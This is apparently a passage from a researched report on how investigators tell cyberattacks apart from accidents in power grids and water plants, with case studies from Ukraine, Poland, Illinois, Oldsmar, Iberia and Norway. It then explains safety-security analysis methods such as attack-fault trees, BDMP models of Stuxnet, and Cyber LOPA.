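Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services soon after the outage. E-ISAC and SANS chose not to name an attacker, arguing that companies could learn to defend themselves without knowing who it was. The US government's alert, published in February 2016, didn't name one either. The current version of the alert, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, attributes the attack to Russian state hackers, but officials added that statement only in July 2021.

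The attackers plainly meant to cut the power and make it hard to restore, but their reasons for some of the other steps were less clear. Analysts first thought the flood of telephone calls was meant to stop customers from reporting where the power was out. Kyivoblenergo later said the calls did have this effect, which mattered because the company had lost its control screens and needed those reports. After reviewing all the evidence, E-ISAC and SANS thought it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers. Both statements can be true, because an action may cause a different harm from the one intended.

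### December 2016

Around midnight on December 17–18, 2016, a large substation just outside Kyiv lost power. It belonged to Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's high-voltage transmission grid. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* gives the loss as 200 megawatts, about a fifth of what the city used at night. A University of Plymouth blog puts the number of people affected at 100,000 to 200,000. Some histories confuse this attack with the one in 2015. Hemsley and Fisher, for example, list 225,000 customers and 30 substations for 2016, which match figures reported for 2015.

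Before Ukrenergo had settled on a cause, its engineers switched to manual control, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter. Paganini (2017), in *2016 Christmas Ukraine power outage was caused by hackers*, reports that Ukrenergo's acting head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, initially said the cause could be an equipment malfunction or outside interference through the data network.

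Nobody had seen a cursor move this time, so the company had to look for traces in its data. Its IT specialists found transmissions outside the standard protocols, which made interference more likely. Within days Kovalchuk was "99 percent" certain of a deliberate attack. The attack of the previous December probably made this one easier to believe. In January 2017 Ukrenergo announced that its preliminary investigation had confirmed the attack. Lincoln Daily News' *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack* reports that investigators were then still establishing a chronology and looking for the point of entry.

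The malware became public in June 2017. The Slovak antivirus company ESET called it Industroyer, and the US industrial security company Dragos called it CRASHOVERRIDE. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) explains that the malware itself opened the breakers and kept them open when operators tried to close them remotely. Switching off dozens of substations in 2015 had required several people working at the same time, but in 2016 the attackers could set the malware to start at a chosen time. One copy was set for 12:27 a.m. in Kyiv. An operator would have seen breakers open and fail to close, which a bug in the control software could also cause.

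In *Anatomy of an attack* (2018), Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos, used recovered logs to trace the intrusion backwards. He found that the attackers were in Ukrenergo's office network by October 2016, and perhaps as early as January, and reached the control network at the start of December. He could not establish how they crossed between the two, partly because records were missing. On December 1 the attackers had turned off logging on the first control-network machine they used, about a minute after they began changing accounts there.

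Investigators also found a custom backdoor on Ukrenergo's machines. Slowik found no sign in the logs that the attackers had used it to deliver the malware that cut the power, and he thought they had not needed it. As with BlackEnergy a year earlier, finding the program did not show that it had caused the outage.

### A test, or sabotage that failed?

An hour without power seemed a small result for such elaborate malware. Marina Krotofil, a Honeywell security researcher who helped with the investigation, told Archer News in January 2017 that the attackers could have done more damage but did not seem to have intended to. She told Reuters that the attack was not meant to be large, but that the attackers had tried to hit more than they managed to. ESET noted that many researchers thought the attack was a large-scale test. Dragos thought in June 2017 that it might have been a proof of concept,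 and saw no evidence that the malware could cause more than a few days of outages.

In 2019 Slowik argued that the attackers had wanted to destroy equipment. His argument depends on their tool for disabling one make of protective relay, a device that detects dangerous currents and disconnects equipment before it burns out. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* sets out the sequence that Slowik inferred. The malware would first cut the power and wipe the computers that operators needed for recovery, then disable the relays. When the operators restored power, a surge could damage the unprotected transmission equipment, and repairs might take months.

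If Slowik is right, the attackers were relying on the operators to restore power quickly by hand, which had worked so well in 2015. Without the computers that would have shown them the state of the relays, the operators could have caused the damage themselves. Restoring power by hand wasn't necessarily a mistake, but checking the protective equipment first may be worth some delay if an attack is suspected.

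Slowik's evidence came from the tools, the order in which the attackers used them and the number of targets. The attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached far fewer. The relay tool contained programming errors and did not work. Together these failures could explain how an ambitious attack produced a short outage. The length of the outage does little to show whether the attack was a limited test or a failed attempt at destruction, because either could have ended after an hour.

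The relay tool is better evidence of a destructive aim, since attackers who only wanted to show that they could turn off the lights had little need for it. But they might have been testing it too. ESET reported the tool in 2017, when Dragos could not confirm that it existed. By 2019 it was central to Dragos's own account of the attack. Slowik acknowledged that even a working tool might not have caused damage, because substations can have other safeguards. The case for a destructive aim is stronger than the short outage suggests, but it remains an inference about what the attackers expected.

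Researchers were more confident about the attackers' identity than about their goals. Dragos called the attackers Electrum and was highly confident that they had direct ties to Sandworm, the group that many researchers blamed for the 2015 attack. Slowik thought Electrum might once have developed Sandworm's tools for industrial systems. Even a firm identification would not have shown whether the group was running a test that night, since the same people could have carried out either kind of operation.

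### Cyberattacks during a war

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's grid operators have had to consider missiles, as well as faults and hackers, as possible causes of an outage. On October 10, 2022, Russia struck energy facilities across the country. The security company Mandiant reported a year later that Sandworm had also caused an outage that day by tripping breakers through a Ukrainian utility's control system. An operator who lost a substation during the strikes could reasonably have blamed a missile for an outage that Sandworm caused.

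Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame hackers for a failure they did not cause. In early December 2026, while Kyiv was suffering long outages from Russian strikes, hackers replaced the home page of the city's electricity distributor with a propaganda image. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that residents relied on the site to cope with the outages. The hackers made the blackouts harder to live with but did not cause them. They also left the name of a pro-Russian group, Matryoshka 424, on the page, which seemed to identify the attackers but only shows whom they wanted people to credit.

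### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes the attacks as coordinated. The attackers used software that destroys data, as those in Ukraine had. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026) says the attackers aimed to break communication between the renewable plants and power distributors but caused no widespread disruption.

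In August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers in the same campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant that December. They had entered through a private mobile data network, a route the agency had not seen attackers use before. *Власти Польши обвинили русских хакеров в отключении турбины на ТЭЦ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, describes a turbine shutdown that could have left 50,000 people without heat. A turbine can stop for many ordinary reasons, so an investigator who looked only at that plant would have had less reason to suspect an attack than one who knew about the others.

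Investigators agreed that these were attacks well before they agreed on who had carried them out. CERT Polska blamed a group called Static Tundra, which analysts link to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The Hacker News (2026) reported that ESET and Dragos had already attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to a different group. The Polish article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* shows that ESET still favored Sandworm in its report on the period to March 2026. Western governments have tied Sandworm to Russian military intelligence, a separate service from the FSB. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally sided with CERT Polska and named Center 16.

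The disagreement may come partly from the two sides considering different evidence. ESET attributed the use of one destructive program in one of the incidents, while CERT Polska was trying to explain the whole campaign. The British and European statement supports CERT Polska's conclusion, particularly if the governments had intelligence that private companies lacked. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong that support is, because governments rarely publish such intelligence.

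Knowing which Russian service was responsible helps in judging what else the attackers might do, though a wind farm with wiped controllers needs the same repairs either way. Sandworm already had a record of causing blackouts. Static Tundra is also called Dragonfly, and Hemsley and Fisher classed Dragonfly's earlier campaign against energy companies as espionage. If CERT Polska is right, a group with a history of spying on energy companies has now tried to damage them, and companies that find it in their networks can no longer assume it is only there to collect information.

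## Illinois, Oldsmar and the Iberian blackout: suspected attacks that were not confirmed

The engineers at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh looked for faults while an intruder was at work, but people can also suspect an attack when there may have been only a fault. In 2011 a state counterterrorism center reported that hackers in Russia had destroyed a water pump in Illinois, but federal investigators found no intrusion. In 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had tampered with Oldsmar's drinking water, and two years later the FBI said it could not confirm this. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, a Spanish judge spent more than eight months investigating possible cyberterrorism and found no sign of it.

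### Illinois, 2011

On November 8, 2011, an employee of the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, Illinois, noticed problems with its control system. *Illinois Water Hack Causes Confusion* (2011), in the trade magazine Control, quotes the state report on the incident. According to the report, a computer repair company checked the system's logs, found a connection from an internet address in Russia and concluded that someone had hacked in. The report also mentioned "minor glitches" over the previous two or three months, which made it easier to believe that an intruder had been in the system for some time.

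The Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center circulated that report on November 10 under the title "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion." According to ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), the center alleged that the intruder had switched the control system on and off until a pump burned out. The center also thought that someone had stolen passwords from the district's software vendor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?* explains that this was alarming because the same passwords would have opened other utilities' systems.

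Someone leaked the report, and Joe Weiss, a control-system security specialist, published details on his blog. By November 18, Krebs on Security (2011) had reported that a cyberattack might have destroyed a pump. Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*, describes dozens of sensational stories, many of which called the case the first time a hacker had destroyed US infrastructure.

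ICS-CERT, the federal team that later investigated the Ukrainian attacks, did not hear of the state's report until November 16. It examined a log file and found nothing to support an intrusion. It then sent people to the site at the utility's request, where they interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected more logs. Thirteen days after the state's report, on November 23, ICS-CERT announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion or stolen passwords, and that there had been no "malicious or unauthorized traffic" from Russia.

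The wording was careful because there had been authorized traffic from Russia. A week later Jim Mimlitz, a contractor with access to the system, explained that he had logged in while on vacation in Russia. He did so five months before the pump failed, according to the Associated Press (2011).

So the log was accurate, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. The login was under Mimlitz's own name, but nobody at the utility knew he had been in Russia. He told reporters that no investigator had called to ask. Chicagoist's *Illinois Water Facility Hacking Story Debunked* (2011) reports his other objection, that the logs contained no sign of the system switching on and off. Even if a thief had used his password, nothing in the record connected the login to the burned-out pump.

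A login from Russia is rare at a small Illinois water district, so it was reasonable to investigate. But the repair company was searching old records after a breakdown, and a search that covers a longer period is more likely to turn up something odd but unrelated. The login came five months before the pump failed, which made it much weaker evidence than a login five minutes before would have been.

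ICS-CERT ruled out an intrusion while it was still investigating why the pump had failed. It could do so because the claim of an attack depended on specific events, such as a stolen password and repeated restarts, that investigators could check one at a time.

The pump failure affected no customers. The false alarm occupied a federal field team, cast suspicion on the vendor and, in the Associated Press's words, set off "a minor panic." ICS-CERT also had to discuss a named utility in public, which it called highly unusual. The agencies then disagreed about whose mistake it was. Federal officials told The Washington Times (2011) that the state center's report was wrong, while a spokeswoman for the Illinois State Police said that several agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, had written it.

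### Oldsmar, 2021

Oldsmar, a small city near Tampa, Florida, supplies water to about 15,000 customers. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reconstructs what happened at its treatment plant on February 5, 2021. Around 8 a.m. an employee saw someone log in remotely and ignored it because colleagues often logged in that way. At 1:30 p.m. he saw a change in the set point for sodium hydroxide, or lye, which the plant adds in small amounts to control acidity. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) recounts early reports that his mouse had moved by itself to open the controls. The set point had gone from 100 parts per million to 11,100. He put it back within minutes.

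The plant had other safeguards, all of which would have worked equally well against a hacker or a typing error. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) quotes the city manager, Al Braithwaite, as saying that alarms for the water's acidity would have alerted staff in time. The water also went to holding tanks before it reached customers, and PBS's *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants* reports the sheriff as saying that a second chemical check would have caught the problem. Good Morning America reported that investigators estimated the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to enter the supply.

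On Monday, February 8, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri told a news conference that "a bad actor" was responsible. Three days later the FBI and other federal agencies blamed "unidentified cyber actors" and pointed to poor password security and an outdated operating system, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. Those weaknesses could have let someone break in, but their presence does not show that anyone did.

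Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), a republished Tampa Bay Times article, gives Braithwaite's account of how people came to believe there had been an attack. The employee reported the change to the sheriff's office. Detectives learned that five of the plant's computers allowed remote access, which the city had set up for a consultant, and assumed that an attacker had used it.

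WaterISAC, the US water industry's information-sharing center, suggested early on that someone might have meant to raise the set point slightly, from 100 to 110 or 111, and failed to delete the old zeros. Replacing only the first digit of 100 with 111 produces 11,100, exactly the figure the authorities gave. The match doesn't prove this explanation, but an attacker had no obvious reason to choose that number.

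In March 2023 Braithwaite, who had by then left his post, told a conference that the incident was a "non-event." He said the FBI had investigated for four months and concluded there was no attack. He said its main theory was that the employee who reported the change had caused it himself by "banging on his keyboard," probably without realizing. In Fox 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, Braithwaite adds that the keystrokes had sent the program through some of its tabs. That could also explain why the controls seemed to open by themselves.

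The FBI made a weaker statement in April 2023, saying it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted cyber intrusion had started the incident. This is consistent with an employee's error, an intrusion that left too little evidence, or perhaps an intrusion by someone who had come across the plant by chance. The FBI did not publicly endorse the keyboard theory. It would not say when it had finished its investigation, whether it had told the city the results or why it had not published them. The sheriff's office said its case was still open, and it released no records.

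In Ukraine in 2015, a moving cursor was close to conclusive evidence of an intruder, because staff at several companies saw the same thing and some filmed it. The public account of the moving mouse at Oldsmar comes from one employee, whose own mistake is the main alternative explanation. Colleagues there also routinely used remote access, so even a cursor that someone else was moving would not have been strong evidence of an intruder. Nobody has publicly explained the 8 a.m. login.

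Later accounts often overstate what this evidence shows. CyOTE, a program at Idaho National Laboratory, still uses "remote access attack" in the title of its *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). In Control's *Misguided response to the Norwegian Dam and Oldsmar "cyberattacks"* (2025), Weiss, whose blog had helped spread the Illinois story, makes the opposite error by stating as fact that Oldsmar was a user error. His broader point that older control devices often keep no forensic records is easier to defend.

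Braithwaite complained that the news coverage made the city's staff look like fools, but the case had a larger effect on policy. CyberScoop reports that Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, cited Oldsmar in Congress in April 2022 to support a $1 billion grant program, and that an Environmental Protection Agency official mentioned it when announcing new rules for water systems in March 2023. Braithwaite said other city managers had thanked him because any request for cybersecurity money had become "an absolute yes." Some of that money was probably well spent, since the plant's weaknesses were real and other utilities shared them. But officials were using the case as evidence of how often and how successfully people attack water plants, and it may not show either.

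### The Iberian Peninsula, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours.

The next day, Judge José Luis Calama of Spain's National Court opened an investigation. In his order, published by the Audiencia Nacional (2025), he wrote that 15,000 megawatts of generation, about 60% of what the country was using, had been lost in five seconds, and that nothing like it had happened before. He said the cause was unknown and cyberterrorism was one possibility. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said the same day that it had found "no intrusion," while Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez refused to rule out any cause, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

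The judge's caution was better justified than the certainty of the officials in Illinois and Florida. Power plants in different provinces had stopped within seconds of one another, as they might in a coordinated attack. But a shared cause could also have stopped them all at once, as with the six safety controllers at Petro Rabigh.

By mid-May the government had ruled out a cyberattack on Red Eléctrica, although Spain in English's *Spanish government rules out that a cyberattack caused nationwide blackout* (2025) reports that it still did not know the cause. That left the companies that run the power plants. El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* lists the checks that the judge considered:

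- The military's cyber command visited five control centers for generating stations and found no attack.
- The government's cybersecurity coordination office made twelve visits to control centers, with the same result.
- The national cybersecurity institute submitted eight reports on the centers it had audited, all negative.
- Police intelligence went through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica without finding any mention of an intrusion.

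The National Cryptologic Center, which protects government networks, also found no harmful activity. Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) reports that Calama closed the case on January 12, 2026. Calama suggested that what remained might be an administrative or civil dispute among the companies in the electricity system.

These searches could have missed an intruder, particularly at a site that nobody visited. The case against an attack became much stronger once engineers could explain the blackout without one. In June 2025, a government inquiry attributed it to several technical failures and poor planning. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel on March 20, 2026. Experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout had not affected, led the panel.

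The panel traced the blackout to excessive voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. On April 28, Spain had too little of this absorption available when it needed it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing, gives several reasons for the shortage.

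Voltage in Spain had begun to vary noticeably at around 10:30 that morning. Power later oscillated across the grid, and the Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure. This raised the voltage, which stayed within limits. Voltage had also dipped at times during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They had to reconnect these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

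The power plants did not make up for this. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose and absorbed less when their output fell. Some conventional plants did not follow their reactive-power targets as closely as the rules required. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage could rise only a little above the limit before generators would disconnect to protect themselves.

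| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 megawatts. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | The grid's frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect. |

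Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Some of these disconnected because their protection settings did not meet the requirements or suit the grid's needs. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

This account explains why the plants stopped almost together, which had looked most suspicious. The same rising voltage reached all of them. It also explains why the voltage had been changing for two hours beforehand, which an attack at 12:32 would not. None of the causes the panel identified was an attack. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, had already said in October 2025 that nothing in the findings pointed to one, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

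Ruling out an attack did not settle who was responsible. In April 2026 Spain's energy regulator, CNMC (2026), opened further penalty proceedings against companies for possible rule breaches, some of them on days other than the day of the blackout. It stressed that opening the proceedings did not in itself mean those companies were responsible for the blackout, which had many causes.

The documented burden of the suspicion was the work done by the court and at least five security bodies. Nobody knew the cause when they began, so their work was closer to a necessary check than to a response to a false alarm.

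### The dam at Bremanger

On April 7, 2025, three weeks before the blackout, a valve opened at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* reports that it released 500 liters of water a second for four hours, or about 7.2 million liters in all. Nobody was hurt. A faulty controller or a careless operator could have caused the same release.

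In this case, later evidence supported the suspicion of an attack. A police attorney confirmed, in an Associated Press report carried by AccessWDUN, that a three-minute video of the dam's control panel, bearing the mark of a pro-Russian group, had appeared on Telegram that April. In August Norway's police security service, PST, linked the incident to pro-Russian hackers. It was also investigating a similar case that it considered connected, according to *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness*, a notice from Havtil, the country's petroleum safety regulator. PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) states that a pro-Russian hacktivist group carried out the operation. It describes the operation as unsophisticated, with limited potential for damage, and cites the attention it attracted as an example of how such attacks can influence the public.

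The mark on the video, like the name that hackers left on the Kyiv utility's home page, is weak evidence of who was responsible. But the video is evidence of a deliberate act, because a fault such as a stuck valve would not produce a recording of the control panel. The attackers wanted publicity, so they supplied the kind of evidence that investigators never found in Illinois and have never made public in Oldsmar. Stuxnet's makers wanted secrecy, so they hid the evidence of their attack. How quickly investigators can confirm an attack therefore depends partly on whether the attackers want people to know about it.

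### Why the first suspicion was an attack

The Illinois and Oldsmar incidents both resembled attacks that people had been expecting. Stuxnet had become public only a year before the Illinois pump failed, and some news stories called the case America's own Stuxnet. CyberScoop said Oldsmar looked like the doomsday scenario that experts had warned of for years. Memorable examples like these make an attack come to mind more easily, but they don't make it a more probable explanation. Pumps burn out and people mistype numbers far more often than hackers attack small waterworks.

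The lack of precedent for the blackout in Spain was no reason to prefer an attack as the explanation. An unusual cause seemed to fit such an unusual event, and the panel's explanation was also unusual, since this was the first European blackout of its kind to result from excessive voltage.

Who investigated first also mattered. Engineers and equipment suppliers made the first diagnosis at Maroochy and Petro Rabigh, but in Illinois a terrorism center wrote the first official report, and in Oldsmar the employee called the sheriff. Detectives are trained to look for a culprit, and one could have entered through remote access. A water engineer might have started by asking what the operator had typed.

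Public pressure then made these judgments harder to revise. Oldsmar's mayor wanted to "put everybody on notice," according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Florida Hack Exposes Danger to Water Systems* (2021). That was a good reason to speak early, because other plants used the same kind of remote access. The sheriff announced an attack after three days, but he could have given the same warning while calling the attack a possibility, as the Spanish judge did. The FBI took more than two years to say publicly that it could not confirm an attack.

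## Methods that combine safety analysis and security analysis

The first investigators at Petro Rabigh and in Illinois each started by looking for one kind of cause, a broken part at Petro Rabigh and a hacker in Illinois. Since the late 2000s, engineers have developed methods for analyzing accidental and malicious causes together, before anything goes wrong. With some methods, they break an accident down into smaller events and calculate its probability. With others, they identify commands that would be dangerous in some situation, regardless of why they are given.

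Designers use the results of these analyses to decide how much protection a plant needs. An investigator can reuse them as a list of possible causes, if the analysts included the actual ones.

### Fault trees and attack trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes. Engineers put the accident, called the top event, at the top. Beneath it they write the events that could bring it about, then the causes of those events, and so on down to basic events such as a stuck valve. Gates join each event to the ones below it. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while an event above an OR gate needs just one of them. If two events are independent and have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the formulas are:

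**AND: p₁ × p₂**

**OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)**

The second formula multiplies the chances that each event does not happen, which gives the chance that neither happens, and subtracts the result from 1.

Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, give a small example in which a drone crashes into a person. Either a damaged rotor (probability 0.7) or a loss of control can cause the crash. The drone goes out of control if its path is miscalculated (0.2) or if messages to it are lost (0.5). These probabilities are unrealistically high, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The chance of losing control is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88.

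These formulas give badly wrong answers when events share a cause, as the six controller shutdowns at Petro Rabigh did.

Security specialists adopted this kind of diagram in the 1990s, about three decades after safety engineers did, and their version is called an attack tree. Its top event is the attacker's goal, and its basic events are steps toward that goal. In the drone example, an attacker who wants to overload the communications must complete two steps, so an AND gate joins them.

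*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 14 methods, points out that gates don't always mean the same thing in fault trees and attack trees. Suppose an intruder has two ways into a system, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The fault-tree formula for an OR gate gives 0.44. In attack trees, analysts typically use the higher probability, 0.3, which assumes that the attacker tries only the better way in. Analysts may also give each step a cost or a required level of skill.

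An attack-fault tree joins the two diagrams. For the drone, the attack becomes another possible cause of lost messages. Suppose, for illustration, that someone carries out this attack successfully with probability 0.1. The chance of lost messages then rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the chance of a crash from 0.88 to 0.892.

This doesn't help much in finding the cause of a crash. Once the drone has crashed, the probability that there was an attack is 0.1/0.892, or about 11%, compared with 10% beforehand. The crash was almost as likely without an attack as with one, so under the odds rule it is very weak evidence. Kolb and colleagues list this as one of the disadvantages of methods based on fault trees, since nothing in the tree distinguishes a failure from an attack once the top event has occurred. They also wonder whether the difference matters. It matters to whoever has to prevent the next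 crash, though it may not to a designer who only wants fewer crashes.

### The missing failure rate

Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but an attack step has no stable rate. Its success depends on the attacker's skill and the plant's defenses, and whether anyone tries it depends on who wants to harm the plant. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* notes that an absence of attacks is often due to a lack of motive rather than means. A motive can appear suddenly, such as when a war begins.

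Analysts have therefore looked for substitutes. Pekaric and colleagues use a public score that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a known software flaw within a year of its disclosure. The score covers attacks anywhere in the world, but an operator needs to know about attacks on one plant. It also leaves out undisclosed flaws and stolen passwords, which attackers used in Ukraine in 2015.

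Some attack-fault trees include a profile of the attacker's resources and skills, which analysts can use to calculate the cost and likely duration of an attack. Pekaric and colleagues chose not to use profiles, because experts have to write them by hand and an inaccurate profile can create a false sense of security.

*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* recommends using these numbers to decide how much confidence a system requires, or to test how strongly a conclusion depends on a guess, but not as a direct measure of risk.

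### Modeling Stuxnet and a pipeline

An ordinary attack tree also shows little about the order of events. For example, somebody had to carry Stuxnet into the plant before it could reach the control system and then damage a centrifuge. Boolean logic driven Markov processes, which engineers first used for safety studies, can represent such an order.

The model looks like a fault tree, but each basic event can change state over time, for example from idle to active to successful. It is a Markov model, which means that the chance of the next change depends only on the present state. Links called triggers keep one part of the tree idle until something has happened in another. A timed step has a rate λ, and the probability that it succeeds within a time t after it starts is 1 − e^(−λt). It takes 1/λ on average, so a step that averages two days has a 63% chance of succeeding within two days. Other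 steps succeed or fail immediately, with a fixed probability of success.

*Modeling the Stuxnet attack with BDMP* (Bouissou, Kriaa and Pietre-Cambacedes, 2012) applies the method to Stuxnet, and *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (Kriaa, 2016) describes the model in detail. Kriaa counted the attack as successful if at least three centrifuges in a group of 164 failed. For one of the two types of controller that Stuxnet targeted, the probability of success rose to 0.6 after about six months and then leveled off. It stayed below 1 because the malware would not always find the equipment it targeted. The attack could succeed through 24 sequences of steps, three of which accounted for 53% of the total probability.

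These results depend on success rates that Kriaa estimated herself, drawing on the writings of security consultants. She compared the six months with evidence that Stuxnet had existed for at least a year before its discovery, and judged the two figures to be of the same order of magnitude. This is a weak check, since malware can keep running unnoticed long after it has done its damage.

The comparison with ordinary attack trees is more convincing. These trees don't record the order of steps, so an analyst who uses one to calculate a probability over time has to assume that all the timed steps begin at once. Kriaa found that this assumption gives grossly wrong results for an attack like Stuxnet, in which most steps had to wait for earlier ones.

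Kriaa also modeled accidents and attacks together, using a hypothetical pipeline that carries a polluting substance. Pollution occurs if the pipe breaks and the protection system fails to stop the pumps and close the valves. She assumed one attack every three years and calculated a 6.2% chance of pollution in a year. The most probable scenario of each kind had the following probability:

| Kind of scenario | Probability in one year |
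|---|---|
| Attack | 4.5% |
| Attack combined with an accident | 0.07% |
| Accident | 0.002% |

The attack in this table is about 2,400 times as likely as the accident. Even if the assumed attack rate were lowered to once in 300 years, the attack would still be more than 20 times as likely, because an accident requires the pipe to break and the protection to fail by coincidence, whereas an attacker can cause both.

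Using these figures as base rates after a real spill would still be unwise, because they are estimates for a hypothetical pipeline. An investigator who used them would start out almost certain of an attack.

### Cyber LOPA

Process plants commonly use a simpler calculation called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. For each event that could start an accident, engineers multiply its yearly frequency by the probability that every layer of protection fails. They add up the results and compare the total with the highest frequency the company will accept. If the total is too high, they add a safety instrumented system to bring it down to that limit. The system's risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability that it fails when needed, so a system that fails one time in 500 has a factor of 500.

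LOPA assumes that the layers fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) shows why this assumption does not hold when engineers take attacks into account. Many plants have a data link between the ordinary control system and the safety system. An intruder who takes over the ordinary controls may be able to use the link to disable the safety system.

Their formula gives the highest probability, p, with which the safety system's own equipment may fail when needed:

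**p ≤ [β − γ₁a − γ₂b(1 − a)] / [γ₃(1 − a) − γ₂b(1 − a)]**

In this formula, a is the probability that a direct attack disables the safety system, and b is the probability that an intruder who already controls the ordinary control system can disable the safety system from there. β is the acceptable frequency of the accident. The three γ terms combine the frequency of events that could start the accident, the reliability of the other layers and the security of the ordinary control system. As a or b rises, the numerator shrinks, so the parts of a less secure safety system must be more reliable.

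Tantawy and colleagues work through an example based on a testbed at Qatar University, in which a simulated chemical reactor could overflow and kill two or more people. The acceptable frequency is one overflow in a million years. Without a safety system, they expect 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ overflows a year. Most of these come from breakdowns of the ordinary control system, which happen once in ten years. One breakdown in a thousand leads to an overflow, because staff can intervene and a dike surrounds the reactor. Dividing the expected frequency by the acceptable frequency gives a required risk reduction factor of 113.

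That is the classical calculation, which assumes that no attack can disable either system. With the example's numbers, the new formula becomes:

**p ≤ [1 − 148.68a − 7.6b(1 − a)] / [117(1 − a) − 7.6b(1 − a)]**

| Case | a | b | Required risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical LOPA | not included | not included | 113 |
| Perfectly secure safety system | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| Design target | 0.003 | 0.0426 | 500 |
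| Design after a security check | 0.004 | 0.03 | about 650 |

Even a perfectly secure safety system needs a slightly higher risk reduction factor than classical layer of protection analysis (LOPA) requires, because an attacker may disable the ordinary controls. Tantawy and colleagues set a design target of 500, based on attack probabilities they considered realistic.

They then supposed that engineers had produced a design with a factor of 600, and that a security check had shown it to be harder to reach through the ordinary controls than planned but easier to attack directly. With the new values of a and b, the top of the fraction is about 0.18 and the bottom about 116. The highest acceptable p is therefore about 0.0015, which requires a factor of about 650. The design would fail this test even though it is more than five times as reliable as classical LOPA demands, and the engineers would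 have to improve either its security or its equipment.

Better equipment can make up for poor security only to a point. If a is above about 0.0067, the numerator is negative, and no safety system can meet the target, however reliable its parts are. Close to that limit, a change of 0.001 in a changes the required factor by around 80%, compared with about 15% when the attack probabilities are low. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance of an attack that precisely.

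Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data on attacks of the kind that exists for equipment failures. They based their probabilities on their own penetration tests and a US database of software flaws. They assumed one successful attack on the ordinary controls every hundred years, but considered it impossible to estimate accurately how often outsiders around the world would try. Kriaa's pipeline model assumes one attempted attack every three years. Neither figure comes from a record of attacks, and the two aren't directly comparable because one counts successful attacks and the other counts attempts.

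### Looking for unsafe commands

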